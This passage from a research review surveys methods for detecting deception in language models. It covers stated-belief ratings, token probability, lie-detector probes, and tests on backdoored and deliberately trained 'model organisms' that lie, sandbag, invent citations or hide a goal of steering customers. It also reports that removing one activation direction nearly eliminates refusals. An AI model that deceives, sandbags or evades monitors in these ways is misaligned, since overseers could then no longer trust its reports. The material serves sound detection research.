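Stated belief did best in all four comparisons, though only narrowly for Qwen on MASK. For GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, however, token probability did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.60 for stated belief, but these figures rest on only about 30 deceptive responses.

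Dilution probably explains part of the difference. In a 500-token response, the probabilities of most tokens have nothing to do with whether the central claim is true. Averaging hides the few that matter, much as it hid a single wrong bit in a long copied string. A direct question avoids this problem because it produces one number about the claim itself.

The low ratings also don't depend on the conversation in which the model deceived. When Qwen and GLM rated the same answers in a fresh conversation, they gave the deceptive ones an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56 and the others 0.77 to 0.81.

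Still, the ratings may track something other than deception. The monitoring model had the correct answer and was instructed not to flag responses that matched it unless they were misleading in some other way. Most of the flagged responses were therefore probably wrong, so a model that only recognized its own errors would also do well on this test. In some scenarios, the meaning of the rating is unclear. Qwen had to describe a counterfeit luxury product so that customers would think it was genuine, and it recommended hinting at luxury without naming a brand. It then rated this answer as almost certainly incorrect. A sales strategy is neither true nor false, so the low rating may have reflected disapproval.

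### False answers that a model rates as true

Stated belief cannot expose a false answer that the model rates as true. Asad and colleagues looked for such answers in backdoored models. Other researchers had trained these models to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name or a morning timestamp. Six of the 12 models behaved as intended and gave enough ratings to analyze.

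One of them was a version of Qwen2.5-72B with the name trigger. Its false answers had an average belief of 0.87, almost the same as the 0.89 for its correct answers. Belief, commitment and token probability were all close to chance at distinguishing false answers from correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56.

In the other five models, token probability reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.98 and often did better than stated belief, which reached 0.62 to 0.85. The 0.98 is the study's best result for average token probability. However, the false answers all came from prompts with a trigger and the correct ones all came from prompts without one, so a score that reacts to the trigger would do equally well.

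It is also doubtful that these models were lying. Their reasoning usually treated the false answer as correct, and GPT-5-Nano, which looked for signs of an attempt to mislead, flagged only 11% to 25% of the false answers.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared four methods for detecting lies by language models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The first uses GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge. It reads the conversation, including the model's written reasoning but not its initial instructions, and gives a score from 0 to 10 for its confidence that the model lied. The second is a classifier based on log-probabilities. After the suspicious answer, the model gets 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The method records how much more likely the model is to answer "yes" than "no" to each, and looks for a pattern associated with lying.

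The remaining two are probes. The Apollo probe is trained on activations recorded while a model states simple facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activations as the model answers whether it lied in its last message.

To study prompted lies, the researchers tested 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under neutral instructions and asked it the same questions again under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

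They then built 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden behavior so that they can test detectors on them. These were based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Others invent citations in answers about AI safety or deliberately do badly at mathematics in English.

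The table gives the medians for three detectors on prompted lies and on the trained organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability classifier | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy fell further than AUROC because it depends on a cut-off. The researchers had set each cut-off so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot replies. A detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99)/2 = 0.52, even if most lies score higher than most honest answers. The two probes therefore still carried information about the trained lies, but their cut-offs no longer separated lies from honest answers well. The log-probability classifier also lost most of its ability to rank lies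 above honest answers.

The detectors may have done worse on the organisms because these models were trained to lie rather than prompted, or because they lied about themselves rather than about trivia. To separate the two explanations, Cooney and colleagues tested the detectors on an untrained model given written instructions for the gender secret. The log-probability classifier and the Apollo probe were still near chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training caused its lower accuracy on the organisms.

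### Reading a text and scoring its statistics

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. This score is partly an artifact of selection, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief.

A statistical score of the same reasoning would probably have missed what the judge found. In one example, the reasoning contains the words "I do know the user is female", followed by a decision to deny it. Changing "do" to "don't" reverses the meaning but changes the gzip-compressed size by a few bytes at most, and would hardly change the perplexity under an outside model. The judge succeeded because it used the meaning of the words. Stated belief is also text, and it did better than token probability in most of the comparisons by Asad and colleagues. What a model writes can therefore be evidence about the model even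 when a text metric fails.

Capable language models can be very good at detecting lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples of lies and honest answers from eight families of models. Qwen3-235B, with only a simple prompt, told them apart with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models were close to chance. Asking a model whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied worked better than asking whether it had lied itself. The near-perfect results may partly reflect agreement between similar models, since GPT-5, another language model, determined the labels.

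EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found that even a small judge model can detect deception well if it works in steps. Its entry in a July 2026 competition used Qwen3.5-9B to examine models of 27 to 120 billion parameters. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the model's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims and classified the reply as honest or deceptive. This method had an average AUROC of 0.93. A judge without these steps averaged 0.76, and its scores on the harder of the two datasets, 0.53 to 0.61, were not much better than guessing. A baseline that used unrelated follow-up questions averaged 0.57.

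Many of the lies in the competition's practice data were plain factual errors, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. A judge can catch these by checking facts, but this doesn't establish what the other model believed. EleutherAI itself notes that a model could hold a belief that never shows in its words.

### Cues other than deception

To find out how much a judge relies on its own knowledge, EleutherAI built a test in which the replies contained no information. It asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each and kept 60 that the model always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. It then paired all 120 with the same sentence, in which the model apologizes and says it doesn't know the answer. The sentence is false for the first 60 questions and true for the others.

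Any score computed from the reply alone, such as a compression ratio, is the same for all 120 replies, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Three judges that were also given the questions reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether the judge Qwen3.5-9B could answer a question correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions where that judge's knowledge was the same, the three judges did no better than chance.

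Models train on much of the same text, so if one can answer a question, another probably can too. The judge's guess is therefore reasonable, but it is based on the question rather than on anything the suspected model wrote. The method would fail for a fact that only one of the two models had learned, such as a secret added by later training.

A detector can also mistake a writer's style for dishonesty. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Their detectors used embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text. A detector caught 89% of the deceptive texts (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the deceptive and honest texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% (0% to 8%) when both kinds came from the same model.

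If most of the deceptive texts in a dataset come from model A and most of the honest ones from model B, a classifier can score very well at detecting deception by recognizing phrases that A uses often, without learning anything about lying. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by giving the detectors honest texts from two different models, which the detectors also separated with high accuracy. Compression ratios and coherence scores can mislead in the same way, because they also differ between models.

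They found a related problem in a model that monitors another model's answers. The monitor rated answers as less suspicious the more often they were correct (a correlation of −0.66), so it largely treated errors as signs of deceit. A third method, which checks whether a model behaves consistently across contexts, caught 67% of the sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5% of honest cases, so the text does contain usable evidence. To show that a detector uses this evidence, a researcher should compare lies and honest answers from the same model, account for correctness, and check that the detector doesn't separate two sets of honest answers.

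Detectors can also fail on kinds of lie they were not trained on. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of their categories of lie to say whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those categories but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, hardly better than a simple prompt. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability worked on another, such as pretending to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. The detectors seem to have learned to recognize particular situations rather than features that lies share.

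### Whether the model believes otherwise

All these results depend on labels marking which answers were lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Much misleading behavior has a simpler explanation. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One could find out by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly skeptical.

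A language model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice raises the same question. It may know the right answer and intend Alice to believe the wrong one, but Smith and colleagues think it has more likely only learned a response to the name. Training a model to say that the sky is green might also have changed what it believes about the sky. If the model has only learned a response, or if its belief has changed, a detector that finds no lie could be right even though its output contradicts the dataset's label.

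It can be unclear whether a model prompted to lie is really lying. A model that plays a company spokesman may be following the conventions of fiction without intending to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts what it said in another conversation isn't always a lie.

Hopkins and colleagues first identified lies by asking a question neutrally and then under pressure, and noting whether the answer changed. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with all the background information, about 25% of the labels changed, as did 46% of the labels for one kind of flattery. Many answers had probably changed by chance, since adding a hint sometimes moves a model toward the user's opinion and sometimes away from it. An uncertain model changes its answer by chance more often, so if every change toward the user's opinion counted as a lie, high entropy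 would seem to predict lying even if no lies had occurred.

Cooney and colleagues tried to establish what the models believed before testing their detectors. They examined seven families of existing model organisms and found only limited evidence that these held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They tested their own organisms on new tasks in which the belief matters but nobody asks about it, such as the French translation. The gender organisms based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the belief in 60% of these tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The organisms that feigned weakness at mathematics mentioned doing so in their reasoning on 94% of new problems.

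This is better evidence than the false statement alone, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that relying on it is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can recognize in some other way, and these may be easier to detect.

### Probes that work on some lies

The problem of labels also affects probes, but some probe failures are too large to be explained by it. After the competition, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a broad collection of datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets and significantly worse than chance on at least one, where honest answers tended to get higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

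Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, traced much of this variation to how researchers train the probe. They gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, then trained probes to tell the two sets of activations apart. Across 2,000 probes trained in different ways, the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the choice of layer 2.7%, and the choice of facts 2.5%.

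A probe using a standard pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.69 over ten datasets. The best single alternative pair reached 0.72. Choosing a different pair for each dataset, such as one about lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.80. On one part of MASK, the standard probe scored 0.37 and the best matched probe scored 0.70. The researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores, so the matched results are optimistic. They still suggest that lying under pressure, inventing information and hiding an ability look different inside the model.

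The activations involved in recognizing a lie may also differ from those involved in telling one. Asad and colleagues trained probes on activations from Qwen and GPT-OSS while the models judged whether finished responses were deceptive, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. When they applied the same probes to activations from when the models were writing those responses, the AUROCs fell to between 0.66 and 0.69, and many randomly chosen directions in the activations did at least as well.

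### Compressing the activations

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, applies the idea of compressibility to activations instead of text. The activations for a passage form a table with one row per token. A standard decomposition splits this table into separate patterns and gives each a strength σ, from the strongest to the weakest. The score, called residual rank, is the share of the total strength that the eight strongest patterns leave out:

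residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

If the eight strongest patterns account for 92% of the total, the residual rank is 0.08. A higher value means the activations are harder to compress.

The experiment compares two versions of GPT-2 that give the same wrong answers. One learned the right answers and also learned to give wrong ones after a trigger word, while the other learned only the wrong ones. The average residual rank was 0.165 for the first version and 0.077 for the second in the smallest GPT-2, and 0.178 and 0.078 in the medium-sized one. Nyoma also used role-play to produce lies in three larger models without special training. Their residual rank was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high for a lie as for an honest answer to the same question.

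Comparing with a model that never learned the truth is a good way to separate lying from being wrong, and text metrics could not make that distinction here because both models give the same wrong answers. But only the first GPT-2 model's prompts contain the trigger word, and in short questions one more word can make a large difference. A passage of eight tokens or fewer has at most eight patterns, so its residual rank is always zero.

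The role-play prompts are also longer than the plain questions, so Nyoma padded the plain questions to match by repeating the word "Note:". Lies still scored higher in all 20 pairs, although the ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33. Repeating one word adds very little variety, so the richer wording of the role-play prompt could still explain part of the gap. The samples were small, with 18 to 40 facts per model, and in the smallest of the three larger models residual rank also rose when the model was merely unsure. The result is a reason to study compressibility inside the network, but it does not support compressing the model's text to detect deception.

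### The best probe results

The most favorable evidence for probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization FAR.AI. The researchers attribute much of their success to more varied training data, which consisted of 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. Half contain a statement that contradicts common knowledge or something established earlier in the conversation, so the labels don't depend on what a particular model believes. The researchers' largest probes also combine activations from many tokens and six layers, whereas a simple probe uses one token and one layer.

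To test the probes, they trained a model to steer certain customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. They compared its denials with the same denials from a model that had no such goal, and left out the reasoning, so no text-only metric could do better than chance at identifying the lies. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, and flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

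The two sets of denials come from networks with different weights, so the probe could have told the networks apart for some reason unrelated to lying, as the detectors that Lin and colleagues studied did with texts. This is less likely because the researchers hadn't trained the probe on these denials. They also asked each of eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, about its hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, and compared its denials. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five organisms and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret.

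The exception was the organism that feigns weakness at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behavior. Their explanation is plausible, but the same organism had mentioned feigning weakness in 94% of new problems. Researchers who attribute a failed detection to the absence of a belief need evidence of that absence from a source other than the detector.

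The cloud-provider model shows why the question is hard. It has the hidden goal only when its instructions describe the user as a business customer. When they say the user is on the free plan, it behaves like the original model. When free users asked about the goal, the probe's AUROC was only 0.75, and it flagged 2% of the denials. Because the weights were the same as before, one can say that the probe missed a lie, but one can also say that the model had no such goal in that conversation and so told the truth.

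Probes also did well outside conversations about hidden goals. When models worked as agents on computer tasks and some had a secret second task, the best probes detected the harmful steps with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a false alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3.

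For hidden goals, however, a much simpler score did as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully, then took the log-probability of the reply admitting a lie minus that of the reply denying one. Across the eight organisms, this difference had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Like average entropy, this score is a probability metric, but it comes from a question about the lie. It can detect a small shift toward admitting the lie even when the model would still write a denial.

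## Studies of activations: when they are needed and how they are validated

Researchers can sometimes do without a model's activations, since a direct question about a lie can work as well as a probe. They need activations to learn how a model arrives at its answers, because networks with the same accuracy can compute their answers differently. This happens in ordinary training as well as in specially constructed cases, such as the two four-unit networks with identical outputs.

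### Equal accuracy, different internals

He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read six bits and report whether the number of ones was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then swapped activations between inputs, a method called an interchange intervention, to find out which units held the running answer.

Suppose a network has read 101, which has an even number of ones. The researchers replace the activations of some units with those from a run on 100, which has an odd number, and let the network read 011. If the replaced units hold the answer so far, the network should output "odd", the correct answer for 100011, instead of "even", the correct answer for 101011. The researchers tested every set of units on all 512 combinations of three three-bit strings to find the smallest set for which the swap produced the expected answer more than 90% of the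 time. Ten networks needed two units, 19 needed three and one needed four.

Language models vary in the same way. Pythia-160m is a small public model whose developers trained it ten times, changing only the random seed. One task was to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate. This time the researchers replaced the outputs of attention heads with those from a prompt that repeated Mary's name instead of John's. Replacing one head's output was enough to change the answer in two runs, while four runs needed two heads and three runs needed three. In the remaining run no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found had five heads. Within a single run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% for most of training, while the share of prompts on which replacing one head's output was enough to change the answer fell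 from 93% to 29%.

These networks matched in accuracy on one task, which is only part of their behavior. Someone with all their output probabilities on many prompts might be able to tell them apart, but neither a benchmark score nor a finished text would reveal the difference.

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) varied the order of training instead of the seed in 20 pairs of image-recognition networks. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same sequence of images of all ten digits. In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Mutlu compared activations at two layers with a similarity score that is 1 for perfect agreement,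 and these matched pairs fell short of 1 by 0.139 on average. The difference had not faded in a longer experiment with five pairs, where the shortfall was 0.190 after 50,000 updates on the shared images.

Whether such a difference matters depends on the claim. Mutlu also trained new probes to recognize digits from the activations. With 500 labeled examples per digit, probes on the two networks differed in accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points. The networks held nearly the same information about digits but arranged it differently. The networks also gave different answers on about 3% of the images, so their behavior differed slightly despite their matching accuracy.

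*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this complication by comparing networks whose outputs match for every input. The networks turn a pixel's coordinates into a color, so a single image, such as a skull, shows all of a network's outputs. Each hidden neuron's activity can also be drawn as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution, and the researchers trained another conventionally to produce the same skull.

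The evolved network kept features of the image largely separate, and changing its weights tended to vary the image in meaningful ways. The trained network split single features into disconnected pieces and tangled them with others, which Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. They suggest that a large language model might have separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, and that this would make it handle unfamiliar material poorly. Networks that draw one picture are weak evidence for this hypothesis, but it concerns the part of understanding that is hardest to see in familiar cases, where both kinds of network produce the same output.

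### Why outputs leave the hidden layers free

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much freedom the hidden layer has in a very simple network. The network multiplies an input x by one matrix to get hidden activations h, and multiplies those by another to get the output y:

h = W₁x, y = W₂h

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is an invertible matrix, can change the hidden activations without changing the output, as with the final layers that Lee and Kondor compared. Suppose two inputs produce the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. One choice of Q changes them to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a similarity of 0.71. Someone who compared the hidden vectors would conclude that only the network with the new weights represents the inputs as related. Braun and colleagues even chose weights that arranged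 the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without affecting the output.

A hidden layer can also carry information that doesn't affect the output. Suppose two networks each receive two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and should output x₁. The first has the hidden layer h = (x₁, x₂), the second has h = (x₁, 0), and both output only the first entry. Their outputs are identical, but a probe recovers x₂ perfectly from the first network's hidden layer and not at all from the second's.

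A network has less of this freedom if it must keep working when its weights change slightly. Errors in W₂ change the output more when the activations are large, and errors in W₁ change it more when W₂ is large, so a robust network keeps both small. Braun and colleagues prove that networks robust to weight noise must use representations that reflect the task. Requiring robustness to noisy inputs or good performance on new data does not impose this limit. Real language models may well be closer to the robust case than to the elephant example, but finding out requires examining their activations or perturbing their weights.

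### Recording and probing

The simplest way to study a model's internals is to record its activations and compare them with what a hypothesis predicts. This worked for the two four-unit networks because the researchers knew in advance how each unit would behave in each network. Nobody has such predictions for the thousands of activations at each layer of a language model, so researchers train probes to search for a property. A successful probe shows that the activations carry enough information to recover the property, but the probe itself may have done much of the computation needed to recover it.

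Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

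| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same, with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score practically the same on the real labels, but the control shows that the large one could have reached a similar score by memorizing. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

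Critics agreed that a control was needed but objected to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is artificially suited to memorizing because it gives each word only one label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure also reflects the complexity of the probe, so a probe that has to memorize needs a long description even if it is accurate.

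Researchers still use control tasks, and now fit them to the specific shortcut that worries them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activation vectors from a written chain of reasoning will lead to success when inserted into another run. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

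Shuffling labels doesn't protect against a badly chosen contrast between prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined attempts to measure whether models notice they are being tested. The usual method takes the average activations on prompts that announce a test, subtracts the average on prompts that sound like ordinary use, and checks how well the resulting direction separates other examples. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and used the same tasks in all 36 combinations.

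Across four Qwen models, the score rose with model size under one combination of prompts (a correlation of 0.94) and fell under another (−0.82). Overall, 21 combinations gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one, so a researcher using a single pair of prompts could have reported either trend. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score, partly because the models were much alike, with averages over all the prompts that differed by at most 0.023 in AUROC. Still, a study using any probe of this kind needs more than one pair of prompts. On a scale where 1 means that a study would rank the models reliably, one pair scored 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise that only to 0.021, whereas unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.54.

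Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions mattered far more for deception probes than the choice of facts. A probe's score therefore depends on both the model and the prompts, so researchers who compare models need to vary the prompts.

### Swapping, removing and adding activations

Even a selective probe that works across many prompts shows only that a property is present in the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

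Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used both a probe and interventions on a task where they could compute the right answer at every step. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. A probe could recover how many brackets were open at each point, a number that seems useful for the task. But removing the directions that carried this number did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the model's attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random one.

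A further experiment by the same researchers suggests that the model does use the depth of nesting. They intervened on the vectors that determine where the attention head attends, and found that depth helps to direct it. A removal that has no effect can mean that the researcher removed the information in the wrong place, or that the model has another copy.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B while the model followed instructions to judge factual statements wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation vector into a small number of components from a large dictionary. They ranked the components by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes to each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 components were in the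 top 100 of both rankings.

Removing the shared components changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of components that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Some of this gap arose because the researchers had picked the shared components partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was narrower on statements that the researchers had not used for the ranking, at 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing the shared components did not make the model honest. With 16 of them removed, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed the other way. The components push the model toward answering "True", whether or not that is correct.

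Other studies find that a probe's success at recovering a property is an unreliable guide to the property's influence on the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear method could often recover a term's broader category from Qwen3 14B's activations, but that changing the activations along the same directions had little effect on the words the model predicted. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. It found middle-layer activations that influenced the count even though a probe could barely recover the count from them. In the final layer, probes on the same image regions recovered the count well, but changing those activations had no effect on the model's count.

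Interventions can give very clear results when a single direction matters. He et al. tested five chat models that refused 65% to 91% of a set of harmful requests. Removing one direction from the activations reduced this to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction of this kind instead made the models refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of harmless requests. An answer counted as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a typical refusal phrase. The experiment establishes that the direction controls refusals of this kind, but not whether it represents harm, disapproval or just a habit of starting a reply with an apology.

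Any intervention can also push a network into a state it would never reach by itself, and its behavior there may be poor evidence of how it normally operates. Swapping in activations from another real input reduces this risk, although the combination may still be unusual. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model kept answering "True" or "False" and that its output probabilities had changed only moderately. Without such checks, a changed answer could just mean that the model had stopped working properly.

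### Missing units and small samples

Access to most of a network may not be enough to determine φ. In the four-unit recurrent network described earlier, suppose a researcher can set the units and record three of them after one update, but never the fourth. The data then contain no information about the fourth unit's reliability, which affects φ. He and colleagues found a case in which every value of φ from 0 to 1.13 bits fits the recordings equally well. The largest possible value for such a network is 1.21 bits, so the recordings exclude almost none of the possible values, and more recordings of the same three units would not narrow the range.

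Longer recordings help only partly when two units are hidden. In a five-unit network, the recordings depend on the product of the two hidden units' fidelities, where a fidelity of 1 means no errors and 0 means a coin flip. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same product as 0.64 and 0.5, so recordings of the other units, however long, cannot be used to distinguish these cases. Setting one hidden unit by hand, even once, makes them distinguishable.

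φ has a further problem that complete recordings don't solve. In the current version of the theory, one finds the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection and then reports that cut's total loss. Suppose one cut severs three connections and loses 0.90 bits, or 0.30 per connection, and another severs one connection and loses 0.31. The first has the smaller loss per connection, so φ is 0.90. If a slight change in the network raises the first cut's loss to 0.96, or 0.32 per connection, the second cut takes over and φ drops to 0.31. He and colleagues found 849 jumps of this kind in 400 random networks. Near such a jump, a tiny error in measuring the network can cause a huge error in φ. A researcher can still establish that φ is at least some value, which is often all that a claim about integration needs.

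Claims about the parts of a language model have the same weakness, because they usually involve a threshold. Researchers might say that three heads are enough to carry an answer if swapping them works on more than 90% of prompts. A set that actually works on 89.5% of prompts will succeed on more than 90 of 100 random prompts about 39% of the time. In practice, He and colleagues found that claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time when estimated from 100 prompts and 16% of the time when estimated from 2,000.

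Searching for the best set of heads and evaluating it on the same prompts makes the estimates less reliable, because the winning set scores well partly by chance. In the Pythia runs, the researchers checked 855 claims that one head fewer would be enough. All were false for the sets that the search had proposed, but 151 appeared true by the search's own estimates.

They address this by drawing new prompts until the evidence for the claim is strong enough, using a rule that limits false claims to 5% however long the test runs. The number of interventions needed depends on how close the true rate is to the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, confirming the claim for a set that works on 92% of prompts takes roughly four times as many interventions as for one that works on 94%. Before testing seven chat models, the researchers wrote down their claims and the number of interventions they expected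 to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims about sets of heads, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each.

### Compression of hidden states

The idea that compression reflects intelligence has also led to scores computed from activations. Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, tested one of them on 18 open models. It starts from the variances λ of a model's activations along perpendicular directions and computes

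compression = −½ Σ ln λᵢ

The score is higher when activations spread out less. Its rank correlation with performance on tests of facts, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge was between 0.83 and 1.00 within each of three model families, but 0.445 across all 18 models.

The logarithm explains much of the failure. Suppose a model's activations have variances of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1 along four directions, which gives a score of 2.30. If the last variance falls to 0.001, the score doubles to 4.61, although that direction already accounted for little of the variance. Real models have many directions with very small variances, and Zang and colleagues found that these contribute mostly noise and make a model look highly compressed. The number of these directions depends on a model's design and training, so the scores of different model families are not on the same scale.

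The score correlated strongly with the number of parameters, at 0.935 across all the models. Like the benchmark "capabilities" that Kearns studied, it may mostly reflect model size. Within a family, larger models are usually better, so a measure of size will also seem to measure ability.

Zang and colleagues propose corrected versions that reduce the influence of the small variances, and the best one has a correlation of 0.965 with ability across all the models. But they developed the corrections after seeing where the original score failed, and they tested only 18 models from three families. A convincing test would use model families that weren't used to design the corrections, and would compare models of equal size.

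### Validating a score

How much validation a score needs depends on what researchers want to claim with it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes between using a language model as a tool, describing its behavior, simulating people with it, and treating it as a model of human thinking. Only the last requires interventions on the model's internals, because it is the only one that involves a claim about mechanism. Describing a behavioral pattern still requires evidence that the score is stable and relates as expected to other measures. Researchers who compare several models may also have to show that the score means the same thing for each of them, a condition that compression of hidden states failed to meet.

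The first step in validating a score for a property such as deception is to test it on cases where other evidence establishes whether the property is present. Researchers could test the perturbational complexity index on people who reported whether they had been conscious. For language models, the nearest equivalent is a model organism that acts on its hidden belief, as in the French translations in the study by Cooney and colleagues. Researchers should choose the cut-off using one set of cases and measure accuracy on another.

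The honest and deceptive cases also have to match in everything else that could change the score: the same model, similar prompts, equal length, and the same proportion of correct answers. Suppose lying raises a score by 0.1 on average and doubling the length of an answer raises it by 0.3. If the lies in the test set are twice as long as the honest answers, the score will seem to detect lies very well, but in use it will mostly flag long answers.

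A stricter test changes the property while keeping the text fixed, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with identical denials from two models. A researcher can check whether the detector is reacting to some other difference between the models by training a third model on something harmless and seeing whether its denials also receive a different score.

The reverse test keeps the property fixed and changes the text or the settings. If a researcher translates an answer, rewords it, or samples it at another temperature without changing what the model believes, a score for deception should stay about the same. Entropy fails this test because it depends on temperature. Lin reports another failure, in which GPT-4's accuracy on one set of questions about false beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object in the story was on a box instead of in it.

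### A worked example with invented numbers

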